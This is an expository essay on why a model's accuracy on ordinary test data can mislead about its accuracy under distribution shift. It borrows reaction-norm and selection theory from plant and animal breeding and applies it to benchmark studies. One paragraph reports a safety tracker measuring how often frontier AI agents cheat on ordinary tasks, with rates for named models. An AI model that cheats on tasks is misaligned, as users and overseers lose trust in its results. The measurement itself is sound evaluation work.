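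Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the point with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. Testing the model on untreated patients would expose the problem, but testing it at a second hospital where treated patients also have tubes would not. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if correlations that don't reflect a cause reverse or become much weaker outside the training distribution. When they reverse, the strong positive relation between accuracy inside and outside that distribution disappears.

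Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend that researchers favor the few that don't. That makes sense for comparing training methods meant to remove shortcuts, but it would be a bad way to estimate how often ordinary accuracy is misleading in practice, because it selects environments where ordinary accuracy is already known to be misleading.

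Including or leaving out a single environment can change the results. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes an experiment with colored digits in which color was positively correlated with the right answer in two environments and negatively correlated with it in a third. Standard models did well in the first two and badly in the third. The gap remained when the researchers added another environment with a positive correlation. When they instead added one with a negative correlation, accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to the median.

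A benchmark's average may also hide harmful shifts within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a procedure called OODSelect to find them. It takes a table of which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly, and searches for the subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their in-distribution accuracy. The researchers then recalculated the correlation with models not used in the search.

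The table shows the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Models | Out-of-distribution examples | Share in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 41% |
| Everyday objects, new photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 30% |
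| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Wild animals, new camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the examples and −0.60 in the subset, which contained three-quarters of them. The signs can differ because a correlation doesn't show how large the models' gains and losses in accuracy are. Suppose model B has higher in-distribution accuracy than model A. On three-quarters of the new patients, A scores 72% and B scores 70%. On the remaining quarter, A scores 50% and B scores 80%. Overall, A scores 66.5% and B scores 72.5%. B scores higher overall because its 30-point gain on the smaller group outweighs its 2-point loss on the larger one.

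A search for test examples on which better models do worse will usually find some, just as a field trial will have some plots where the better variety happened to do worse. Growing both varieties on the same plots next season would show whether the pattern repeats. Testing the subset on fresh models is a similar check, and the correlations stayed negative. They also stayed negative, though at a different strength, when the search used one family of designs and the check used another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the procedure does not simply pick out hard cases.

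Wrong labels may still be part of the explanation. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labeled "disease", a better model is more likely to disagree with the label and be marked wrong. A modest number of such examples, mixed with neutral ones, could make a large subset look inverse. The check on the hardest examples is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, but only new labels from doctors could settle the question. The subsets do have some recognizable content. The chest X-ray subset has a higher proportion of patients with a particular group of lung-lining conditions (68%, against 61% overall), and the wild animal subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

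The subsets also depend on the models. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures with text and were not specially trained on these datasets, showed positive correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected examples. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of examples may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. They write in the preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an effect of pooling different examples, but in the conference version only that it "can be" one. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the results in the table vary so much.

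They also discuss an opposing view, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't spurious if it still helps on the new population as a whole. The disagreement is partly about whom the test is for. A hospital that wants the fewest errors overall should choose B. If it needs to protect the patients for whom B is worse, it has to count those patients as a separate test environment.

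### Lewontin's argument about local results

Geneticists had a similar argument decades earlier. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to colleagues who divided human differences into a genetic share and an environmental share. He called the method "a local analysis" because its results depend on which genotypes and environments are in the sample. If two reaction norms cross at a moderate temperature but nearly everyone in the sample lives in the cold, one genotype will look better everywhere and the interaction will seem negligible.

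The same thing can happen with two image classifiers. Suppose A scores 90% on sharp photographs and loses 4 points per step of blur, while B starts at 80% and loses 2. They tie at step 5. The table shows what three engineers would find if each tested both models over a different range of blur. The interaction variance extends the earlier two-environment calculation to more steps.

| Steps tested | A's average lead | Variance between models | Interaction variance |
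|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 8 to 10 | −8 | 16 | 1 |

All three engineers do the arithmetic correctly. The first and third find a large difference between the models and almost no interaction, yet they recommend different models. The second finds no difference on average and a lot of interaction.

Lewontin allowed one exception, which is that the choice of environments doesn't matter if the gap between genotypes is the same in all of them. But a small interaction in a narrow range of environments is no evidence that the gap is the same everywhere, as the first engineer's results show. Lewontin also anticipated the objection that every sample differs somewhat from the whole. He answered that ordinary sampling aims to represent a defined population fairly, whereas the environments people happen to live in are a product of history. Much the same is true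 of benchmarks, which often exist because the images were already available.

Lewontin's closing advice to geneticists, to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities", is too strong for trained models. He was writing about people, whom no one can test in several environments the way engineers test a model. He also accepted that variances are useful for predicting the result of selection, which is much of what an engineer wants from them. His argument does limit what Miller and colleagues' lines can support. An R² of 0.997 reliably describes those models on those two sets of pictures, but it is a poor basis for predicting performance at a hospital whose pictures are in neither set.

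### Near-ties in recent comparisons

Most people who consult a ranking of language models are choosing between a few models near the top, so they face the restricted range again. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) measures how often such close comparisons depend on the choice of test questions. It uses five benchmarks published between 2019 and 2024, with 204 to 673 open models per benchmark. The models come from five families, including Llama and Qwen.

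Some questions favor one family of models over others of equal general ability. Zheng and Yang identified these questions using the models uploaded by half of the organizations and people. They then kept the half of the questions with the least favoritism and used them to rank the other uploaders' models, weighting the questions to preserve the balance of topics and difficulty. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random selections of questions with the same size and balance.

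The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs they order differently, was between 0.90 and 0.95. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.99. Of all pairs from different families, 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. The table gives the results for pairs that started within one percentage point of each other.

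| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed, least-favoritism questions | Reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than a point was hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which model would lead on the less partial questions. Judging by the random selections, using fewer questions accounts for all of this effect on WinoGrande and between a third and three-fifths of it on the other four benchmarks. The remaining effect was 17–29 points, but it fell to 8–23 when the researchers adjusted for ability with a different statistical model. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, and Zheng and Yang don't claim that their selected questions make a better test.

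A change in conditions can also reverse larger leads. Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, studied models that make predictions from a company's linked database tables after receiving some solved examples. They gave the solved examples extra columns derived from the answers, but left those columns out of the records to be predicted. They then checked whether this changed how each of four variants compared with a baseline model across 13 tasks.

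With extra columns in the main table, the order reversed in 14 of the 24 comparisons that were not ties. With all 20 of their columns, spread over several tables, it reversed in 8 of 20. Reversals also occurred in conditions where the typical change in score rounded to zero, because the models had been close to begin with. Of the 32 reversals in total, 24 remained when Upendra and colleagues required a lead of more than 0.005 (on a scale from 0 to 1) both before and after, and 20 remained at 0.01, so near-ties don't explain all of them. The counts are small and all four variants share one baseline, so a single odd baseline score can cause several reversals. The researchers therefore report the counts without treating the percentages as estimates for relational models in general.

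Safety tests of the newest models have the same pooling problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, scores 20 models on how often they cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a score of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An average of 8.0% could mean that a model cheats 8% of the time in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company that plans to use the model for something like one of those two scenarios would need the separate scores. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but it could publish scores for each scenario without revealing the items.

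### Rules for choosing both sets

1. Compare the models that someone will actually choose between. A correlation across 200 designs doesn't help an engineer who has to pick one of ten seeds.
2. Report the standard deviation of the in-distribution scores next to every correlation, so that readers can see how wide the set is. If the models fall into families, calculate the correlation within families too.
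3. To find out whether a trade-off exists, include models that normal practice would throw away, such as early checkpoints and models trained to rely on other features.
4. Choose the environments from the intended use, before seeing any scores. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a helpful distinction between diversity shift, where the inputs are of a kind absent from training, and correlation shift, where a misleading association changes or reverses. A new make of scanner is an example of the first, and X-rays of untreated patients without chest tubes are an example of the second. A set of environments that contains only the first kind can easily miss a shortcut.
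5. Leave out one environment at a time and repeat the analysis. If the conclusion depends on a single environment, name it.
6. Publish every model's score in every environment, and in every group that users may care about separately.
7. When an algorithm has picked the test examples, confirm the result with new models and, if possible, new examples. Such a subset is a stress test, and its correlation is no estimate of what will happen in ordinary use.
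8. Treat a lead of less than a point as a tie until it has held up on several different selections of questions.

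## Fitting a reaction norm to a measured shift

A correlation between two environments gives no information about a third. But engineers can sometimes measure how far a test departs from ordinary data, for example by the amount of blur in its photographs. They can then fit a line to each model's scores and predict its performance at untested levels of blur.

### The straight-line model

The simplest reaction norm is

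g(e) = a + b·e

where e is the size of the shift. The level a is the model's true performance in the reference environment, e = 0, and the sensitivity b is the change in performance per unit of shift. For trained models, the natural reference environment is the ordinary test.

Two models perform equally well where a₁ + b₁e = a₂ + b₂e. Solving for e gives the crossing point:

e* = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

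One classifier starts at 90% and loses 4 points per step of blur, and the other starts at 80% and loses 2, so the formula puts their crossing at (90 − 80)/(−2 + 4) = 5 steps. The crossing matters to engineers only if that much blur will occur in use.

For a whole set of models, let L be the variance of the levels, S the variance of the sensitivities and C the covariance between the two. The variance of performance at shift e is

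L + 2C·e + S·e²

and the covariance between performance at e₁ and at e₂ is

L + C·(e₁ + e₂) + S·e₁e₂

Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations gives the cross-environment correlation. The table shows the results for L = 4, S = 1 and C = 0.

| Shift | Standard deviation | Correlation with e = 0 | Correlation with e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.5 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| −2 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 0 |
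| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Correlations are higher between similar shifts than between distant ones. *Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters* reports this pattern in heifer fertility, where the correlation stayed above 0.80 between similar environments and fell below 0.80 as the environments became less similar.

Setting C to zero is a common simplification. Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, justify it by assuming that a population that has long lived near the reference environment varies least there. They also note that stress often reduces genetic variance instead of increasing it.

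When C is not zero, the spread can shrink before it grows. *Detection of unrecorded environmental challenges in high-frequency recorded traits* gives estimates of L = 0.016, S = 0.038 and C = −0.011 for the daily feed intake of lambs. The spread is smallest at e = 0.011/0.038, or 0.29 units of stress away from good conditions.

The correlation between level and sensitivity was −0.46. The researchers conclude that breeding for a bigger appetite in good conditions would produce lambs that eat less under stress, but the covariance formula doesn't support this for moderate stress. The covariance between appetite in good conditions and appetite at stress level e is 0.016 − 0.011e, which is negative only when e exceeds about 1.5. At e = 1, the correlation is still about 0.22. A negative correlation between level and sensitivity brings the lines closer together as conditions shift, but reverses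 their ranking only if the shift is large enough.

### When all models tie on ordinary data

If every model performs equally well at e = 0, then L and C are both zero. The standard deviation of performance across models at shift e is then √S times the size of the shift. The correlation between the models' performance at two shifts is +1 if the shifts go in the same direction and −1 if they go in opposite directions.

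The toy models that divide their weight between two features, x₁ and x₂, behave this way. The table gives the absolute error of three such models when one feature drifts and the other stays correct.

| Weight on x₁ | x₁ drifts by 4 | x₁ drifts by 2 | No drift | x₂ drifts by 2 | x₂ drifts by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

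Each model's error rises in both directions, so its reaction norm bends at zero, but the difference in error between any two models follows a straight line. The model with a weight of 0.9 has an error 1.4 lower than the model with a weight of 0.2 when x₂ drifts by 2, and 2.8 lower when x₂ drifts by 4. When x₁ drifts, its error is higher by the same amounts. An engineer who tested only drifts in x₂ would get the same ranking from every test and would choose the model that does worst when x₁ drifts.

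### Choosing the environmental variable

Blur has a natural scale, but two fish farms or two hospitals can differ in dozens of ways. Sae-Lim and colleagues faced this problem with rainbow trout, whose families ranked very differently on four farms. They fitted straight-line reaction norms separately to each of five variables that might explain the differences.

They judged each variable by how well the lines fitted the fish's weights and how closely the implied correlations matched the ones they had estimated by treating each farm as a separate trait. In the table, a higher log-likelihood means a better fit, and a lower squared deviation means a closer match.

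| Variable | Log-likelihood, relative to age | Mean squared deviation of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Age at harvest | 0 | 0.17 |
| Water temperature | 3.1 | 0.19 |
| Age × temperature | 32.5 | 0.09 |
| Dissolved oxygen | 38.8 | 0.14 |
| Variation in day length | 43.0 | 0.12 |

Day length fits best, and age multiplied by temperature gives the closest correlations. Sae-Lim and colleagues name these two as the likely causes, although oxygen fits better than age multiplied by temperature. None of the five fits nearly as well as the separate-trait model, which scores 114 on the same scale. The researchers acknowledge that with four farms they have little power to identify the cause.

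They used straight lines because a cubic curve can pass through any four points, so even a meaningless variable would have reproduced the separate-trait correlations exactly. A straight line can fail to reproduce them, and how it fails is informative. The water averaged 13.8°C in Washington and 13.4°C in Peru, so a line based on temperature treats the two farms as almost the same environment and implies a correlation close to 1 between them, far above the separate-trait estimate.

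Engineers who create the shift themselves can, for example, add blur in twenty steps and change nothing else. When the shift comes from a new hospital, they have no more control over what changes than the fish breeders do.

### Why a steep slope can mislead

The slope of a reaction norm is a common measure of stability, but it doesn't separate changes in rank from changes in spread. If the best genotypes have the steepest slopes, the lines can fan out without crossing.

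Falconer showed how to separate changes in spread from changes of rank. When the reference is the average environment, the squared correlation between level and slope is the share of the variance in slopes that comes from a change in spread. In the barley trials that Waters and colleagues analyzed, the correlation was 0.76, so about 58% of the variance in slopes came from a change in spread and 42% from changes of rank.

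To remove the effect of spread, Waters and colleagues predicted each genotype's slope from its level and kept the remainder:

b* = b − (C/L)·a

Here a and b are deviations from the average genotype. If C/L is 0.5, a genotype 2 units above average should have a slope 1 unit above average. If its slope is actually 1.3 units above average, its adjusted slope is 0.3.

This adjustment more than tripled the slopes' correlation with a rank-based measure of stability. Some of that increase arises because the researchers constructed both measures to be unrelated to overall yield. High-yielding barley had also looked unstable, but the adjustment lowered the correlation between level and slope from 0.73 to −0.08. An engineer who finds that the most accurate models have the steepest slopes should check whether the pattern remains after the same adjustment before calling them fragile.

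Noise can also be mistaken for a change in spread. In a study of sheep, *Genomic analysis of the slope of the reaction norm for body weight*, the genetic variance appeared to grow by 177% along the environmental gradient when the researchers assumed equal noise in every environment, but much less when they estimated the noise separately for each one. Test noise varies with difficulty. If all n examples in a test are equally hard, the noise variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the model's accuracy, so it is almost nine times as large at 50% accuracy as at 97%.

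### Finlay-Wilkinson, AMMI and factor-analytic models

Instead of choosing an environmental variable, breeders can use the average yield of all the genotypes in each environment, a method called Finlay-Wilkinson regression. Waters and colleagues used a version of it for their barley. According to Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Significance and Stability Analysis of Genotype-Environment Interaction using GxEStat*, a genotype with a slope near 1 adapts broadly, one with a higher slope is more sensitive to the environment, and one with a lower slope is more resistant to change.

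In the blur example, the average of the two classifiers falls by 3 points per step. The classifier that loses 4 points has a slope of 4/3, and the one that loses 2 has a slope of 2/3. The method needs only scores, so engineers could use it as easily for a new hospital as for blur.

But two tests can be equally hard for different reasons. The ResNet-50 classifiers had almost the same average accuracy on photographs with changed contrast as on photographs with motion blur, but their accuracy on one kind of damage did not clearly predict their accuracy on another. Yet Finlay-Wilkinson regression implies that the models should rank almost identically on both tests, because it positions tests by their average accuracy.

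AMMI, short for additive main effects and multiplicative interaction, finds the gradients in the scores themselves. It subtracts the average effects of each genotype and each environment, then applies principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns in what is left. Suppose the two classifiers score as follows:

| Classifier | No blur | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 50 |
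| B | 80 | 70 | 60 |

A and B both average 70, and the three tests average 85, 70 and 55. Subtracting these effects leaves +5, 0 and −5 for A, and −5, 0 and +5 for B. That is a single pattern (5, 0, −5) multiplied by +1 for A and by −1 for B. The pattern puts the blur levels in the correct order, although AMMI used no information about blur. Real data may contain several patterns, and Qin and colleagues note that a genotype with scores near zero on them is stable.

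A factor-analytic model is similar, but it treats the genotypes as a random sample from a population. It describes each genotype's performance in an environment as

(loading × genotype's sensitivity), summed over the common factors, + a remainder specific to that environment

The loadings act as unknown environmental variables. For the trout, the loadings of the single common factor correlated at −0.91 with age multiplied by temperature but only 0.32 with day length, although day length had given the best-fitting reaction norms. The factor accounted for 63% of the genetic variance in West Virginia but 26% in Peru, where much of the genetic variation in growth was therefore specific to that farm. A second factor might have captured some of this variation, but Sae-Lim and colleagues would have needed at least five farms to fit one.

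The barley trials show that straight reaction norms can overestimate the correlation between environments. The estimated correlation averaged 0.96 with straight reaction norms but 0.50 with the best-fitting factor-analytic model. Its two common factors together explained 73% of the genetic variance on average. The model took about six hours to fit, compared with two minutes for the straight reaction norms.

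The number of gradients needed can also depend on the trait. Huquet and colleagues summarized the conditions on French dairy farms as a few gradients. One gradient, a herd's specialization in either milk volume or fat and protein content, was enough to model the milk's fat and protein content. For the yields of milk, fat and protein, the best model added a second gradient for how intensively the farmer managed the herd.

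### Measuring a model's reliance on a cue

A recent method for choosing vision-language models, which answer questions about images, uses essentially the same line as the breeders. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, predict a model's error rate as

error on source questions + reliance on a cue × size of the shift

A cue is anything in the image that might suggest an answer, such as the rest of the scene. The source questions come from data the engineer already has. In the main experiments, the questions ask whether an object is present, and the shift is the share of questions in the new environment for which the cue suggests the wrong answer.

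This definition of the shift gives a reason to expect a straight line. If a model has an error rate of E₀ on ordinary questions and E₁ on misleading ones, then its error rate on a mixture with a share e of misleading questions is

(1 − e)·E₀ + e·E₁ = E₀ + e·(E₁ − E₀)

The line is exact as long as E₀ and E₁ don't change between the source data and the new environment.

To measure reliance on the scene, Mohammad and Younis digitally erased an object from each of 100 photographs, left the things that usually appear near it, and asked the models whether the object was there. They subtracted each model's error rate for an unrelated missing object in the same photographs, so that damage from the editing would not count as reliance. To estimate the size of the shift, they ran a separate detector on the new images. The detector needed 650 to 1,200 labeled examples, but the models never had to run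 on the new images.

They also prove that the ranking must depend on the target environment. Suppose model A makes more errors than B in one environment and fewer in another. A score that gives each model a single number must put them in the same order in both, so it is wrong in one. The number of pairs that swap is therefore a lower bound on the ranking errors of any such score. The proof does not give the number of swaps, but there were probably many in their data. For 18 models, the ranking by errors about random objects had a correlation of −0.15 with the ranking by false reports of objects that the scene suggests.

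InternVL3-14B had the lowest source error. As misleading scenes become more common, the fitted lines cross, and the predicted best choice switches to Qwen3-VL-2B when these scenes make up 23% of the questions and to Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 35%.

In tests with predictions fixed in advance, 80% of the questions were misleading. On new images from two collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, choosing a model by the full formula rather than by source error alone lowered the chosen model's error rate from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third collection, COCO, both methods gave an error rate of about 6.5%.

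Across 87 other test sets, the formula and source error selected different models 29 times, and the formula's choice was better 27 times. Only four pairs of models account for all 29 cases, so the cases are not independent. The tests fixed in advance are narrower still, because in all of them the formula replaced InternVL3-14B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they mostly test a single crossing. A simpler rule, always using the model with the fewest false positives on a standard benchmark, also selects Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But over a wider range of test sets, that rule's choices trailed the best model by 4.4 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the formula's.

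### Quality and stability in traffic prediction

Engineers can also rank models separately by level and by sensitivity, and the two rankings may differ. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, tested models that predict vehicle movements for self-driving cars. They created three shifts by holding back scenes with many irrelevant road users (whom they then removed), scenes with more potential for accidents, and scenes with unfamiliar road layouts.

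Their quality score compares a model's errors with those of a naive model that uses only the car's past movement. Their stability score compares a model's errors under a shift with its errors on a random split of the data. Higher is better for both. The table gives the average scores over all three shifts, and over the two that remain after excluding road layouts.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Quality, without road layouts | Stability, without road layouts |
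|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.946 | 3.18 | 0.975 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.843 | 2.37 | 0.806 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.990 | 2.44 | 0.980 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.971 | 1.92 | 0.966 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.034 | 1.00 | 0.954 |

Over all three shifts, the two rankings are nearly inverse, with a rank correlation of −0.8. This is weak evidence that good models are fragile, because with five models, a correlation at least that negative would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The correlation also depends on the road layouts, and is +0.6 without them. The roads that Navarro and colleagues held back were mostly long and straight, which suits a model that uses only the car's past motion. The naive model's final position error was 7.7 meters on those roads, compared with 10.7 meters on the random split.

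Which model looks more stable can also depend on the units. In the test with irrelevant road users, the naive model's final position error grew less than Wayformer's in percentage terms (12% against 21%) but more in meters (1.4 against 0.5). Wayformer was far more accurate both before and after the shift, so the two reaction norms did not cross. Navarro and colleagues point out that a weak model may degrade little because it had little accuracy to lose.

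They also trained each model only once per benchmark and attribute all the differences to the shift. Some could come from the seed.

### Is one gradient enough?

If models tie on ordinary data and differ along a single gradient, their scores on any two stress tests should have a correlation of +1 or −1, apart from noise. The 100 BERT-large models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned nearly tied on ordinary data, with scores within about a point of one another, but their stress-test scores were only weakly correlated. Accuracy on HANS, which tests for crude shortcuts, had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.2 with accuracy on each of the other tests.

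Noise can't account for all of this. D'Amour and colleagues ran an antonym test and a spelling-error test, each in two versions that used different texts. The two versions of each test had a correlation of 0.8. The product of their reliabilities must therefore be at least 0.8², or 0.64, so neither reliability can be lower than 0.64. The highest correlation between an antonym test and a spelling test was 0.2. Correcting it for noise gives at most 0.2/0.64, or about 0.3. This estimate is uncertain because the models come from only five pretraining runs, but it is far below 1.

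One line may therefore describe different amounts of the same kind of change, but these tests need several gradients, and even some shifts that sound alike need separate ones. Mohammad and Younis measured how much models relied on text in a photograph when the text denied that a visible object was there. Models that relied more on these denials tended to suffer less from stickers that named an absent object (correlation −0.50). Reliance on pasted labels that named an absent object predicted the sticker failures, with a correlation of 0.76 across 30 models.

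Adding up the separate effects of several cues also only approximates their combined effect. In tests that combined cues, the increase in error was more than 10 points below the sum of the separate increases in 36% of cases and more than 10 points above it in 8%. Mohammad and Younis expect such shortfalls when a model already fails most of the questions.

### Predicting beyond the tested range

Even a perfectly straight line becomes unreliable far from the data. Suppose an engineer tests a model at e = 0 and e = 1, and each score has an independent standard error of s. The prediction at shift e is (1 − e) times the first score plus e times the second, so its standard error is

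s·√((1 − e)² + e²)

If each test score has a standard error of s, the predicted score has a standard error of 0.71s halfway between the tests and 5s at e = 4. If s is 0.4 points, the standard error at e = 4 is 2 points, which is enough to hide most differences between seeds.

Testing across a wide range of conditions helps more than testing at closely spaced ones. In *Environmental Context of Phenotypic Plasticity in Flowering Time in Sorghum and Rice*, Guo, Wei and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fitted reaction norms to subsets of their growing environments. The estimates agreed with the overall pattern when the subset covered a wide range of conditions or included many environments.

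The reaction norm may also be curved. A classifier that starts at 90% accuracy and loses 4 points per step of blur would reach −10% after 25 steps, which is impossible. A cubic curve fitted the barley data significantly better than a straight line, but many of the individual curves became erratic once Waters and colleagues adjusted them for spread, so more flexible curves are not a safe way to extrapolate.

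A slope can also fail to carry over when the size of the shift is well within the tested range. On the COCO test sets with mostly misleading questions, Mohammad and Younis's formula predicted an average error rate of 37.0%, but the actual rate was 7.8%. The images were familiar, since the reliance measurements also used COCO photographs. But those measurements relied on erasing objects from the photographs, and natural questions about missing objects turned out to be much easier. All 21 models answered about 70% of the misleading COCO questions correctly, compared with 31% of those from OpenImages. An engineer should therefore score a few models on real examples from the new environment before trusting a slope from edited ones.

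## Predicting what selection in one environment gains in another

Breeders estimate correlations between environments largely to decide where to select. A breeder who wants maize for poor soil can select plants on poor soil. Selecting them on rich soil, where good plants are easier to recognize, may also work if enough of the gain carries over. Engineers face the same decision when they need a model for a new hospital. They usually pick the model with the highest validation score, which is measured on labeled examples set aside for choosing between models. Those examples normally come from the old hospitals.

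### Falconer's ratio

When a breeder keeps the highest-yielding plants, the selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which their average measured yield exceeds the mean of all the plants. For normally distributed yields, i is 1.27 if the breeder keeps the top quarter of a large population, and 2.25 on average if the breeder keeps only the best of 50 plants.

Some of that lead is luck. The correlation between measured yield and genetic merit is h, the square root of heritability. The selected plants are therefore only i × h genetic standard deviations above the mean in genetic merit. Call the environment of selection 1 and the target environment 2, and let σ₂ be the genetic standard deviation in the target. Selecting in the target itself gains

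direct gain = i × h₂ × σ₂

Selecting in environment 1 gives a genetic lead of i × h₁ standard deviations there, and a fraction r of it carries over, where r is the genetic correlation:

indirect gain = i × h₁ × r × σ₂

Dividing the second by the first gives Falconer's ratio:

indirect gain / direct gain = r × h₁ / h₂

At equal selection intensity, selecting in environment 1 produces a larger gain in environment 2 than selecting there directly if r is greater than h₂/h₁. In the Mexican maize trials, heritability averaged 29% lower in nitrogen-poor soil, so h₂/h₁ would be √0.71, or 0.84. A breeder who wanted maize for that soil would do better to select on rich soil only if the genetic correlation were above 0.84. Falconer thought in 1952 that indirect selection would seldom produce the larger gain, and that only a large expected increase in heritability could justify it. Indirect selection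 can also be better if the breeder can test many more plants in environment 1, because the ratio of indirect to direct gain is also proportional to i₁/i₂. Choosing the best of 100 plants instead of the best of 10 raises the selection intensity, i, from 1.54 to 2.51.

### Mice on good and poor diets

Falconer tested the theory on mice, measuring their growth between three and six weeks of age on two diets. The good diet was normal laboratory food, and the poor diet was the same food diluted with 50% ground oat husks, which cut growth by about 20%. For 13 generations, Falconer selected one line for fast growth on the good diet, another for fast growth on the poor diet, and two lines for slow growth. The second litters of each line ate the other diet, so Falconer could measure both the direct and the indirect gain in every generation.

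The ratio can also be used to estimate r from the two gains. After seven generations, growth on the good diet had risen by 2.26 grams in the line selected on that diet and by 1.55 grams in the line selected on the poor one. With the heritabilities and selection intensities taken into account, these gains give an r of 0.75. The other three comparisons gave 0.66, 0.57 and 0.19. Three of the four estimates roughly agree, but if the theory were exactly right, all four would differ only by chance.

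The theory failed in later generations. Falconer also estimated r from the gap between the fast and slow lines. The first four generations gave 0.67 for growth on the good diet and 0.65 for growth on the poor one, but the next nine gave 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation, and −0.02. Falconer's explanation was that selection had changed the heritabilities and the correlation.

By the end, the mice selected on the poor diet grew as fast on the good diet as the mice selected on the good diet. They were also leaner and better mothers, and only they had improved on the poor diet. Falconer concluded that breeders should select under the worst conditions the animals will face. The experiment had no replicate lines and compared the selected mice with unselected ones in only one generation, but an earlier mouse experiment had given the same result for fast growth.

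### Selecting against the environment

Falconer returned to that advice in 1990, in a review of seven selection experiments on fungi, mice, pigs and flour beetles. He called selection antagonistic when it pushes a trait in the opposite direction from the environment, such as selection for fast growth on a poor diet. He called it synergistic when both push the same way, such as selection for fast growth on a good diet. Jinks and Connolly had proposed in 1973 that antagonistic selection makes reaction norms flatter and synergistic selection makes them steeper.

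Of 42 selected lines, 12 broke this rule. Falconer could not tell whether the exceptions were real or came from measurement error, but showed that real exceptions can occur. Selecting upwards in the good environment gains i × h₁ × σ₁ there and i × h₁ × r × σ₂ in the poor one. If r × σ₂ is larger than σ₁, performance improves more in the poor environment and the reaction norm becomes flatter, contrary to the rule. A weaker rule, that reaction norms are flatter after antagonistic selection than after synergistic selection, held in all 21 comparisons.

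The original rule could easily fail for trained models, because their accuracy often varies much more on shifted data than on ordinary data. Jordan's ResNet-18 image classifiers have a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.179 on ObjectNet. If the true correlation between accuracy on the two datasets were above 0.034/0.179, or 0.19, choosing the model that does best on ordinary photographs would reduce the expected drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs to ObjectNet.

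Falconer also withdrew the claim that antagonistic selection should be the best way to improve average performance over both environments. Antagonistic selection did better in 14 of the 21 comparisons and worse in five, with two ties. But in theory, if one type of selection is better for raising the average, the other must be better for lowering it, so antagonistic selection can't be better at both. Three further experiments on mice and rats found no difference between direct and indirect gains. The mouse results therefore don't give engineers a good reason to select on the hardest test. A better reason is that the models differ more on that test, so there is more to gain.

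### What a validation score can gain

For trained models, reliability takes the place of heritability, and the expected gain from choosing by validation score is

i × observed correlation × observed out-of-distribution standard deviation

This formula needs no correction for test noise. Noise in the validation score makes the choice of model worse, so the formula should include it. Noise in the out-of-distribution scores lowers the correlation and raises the standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels if the two tests use separate examples.

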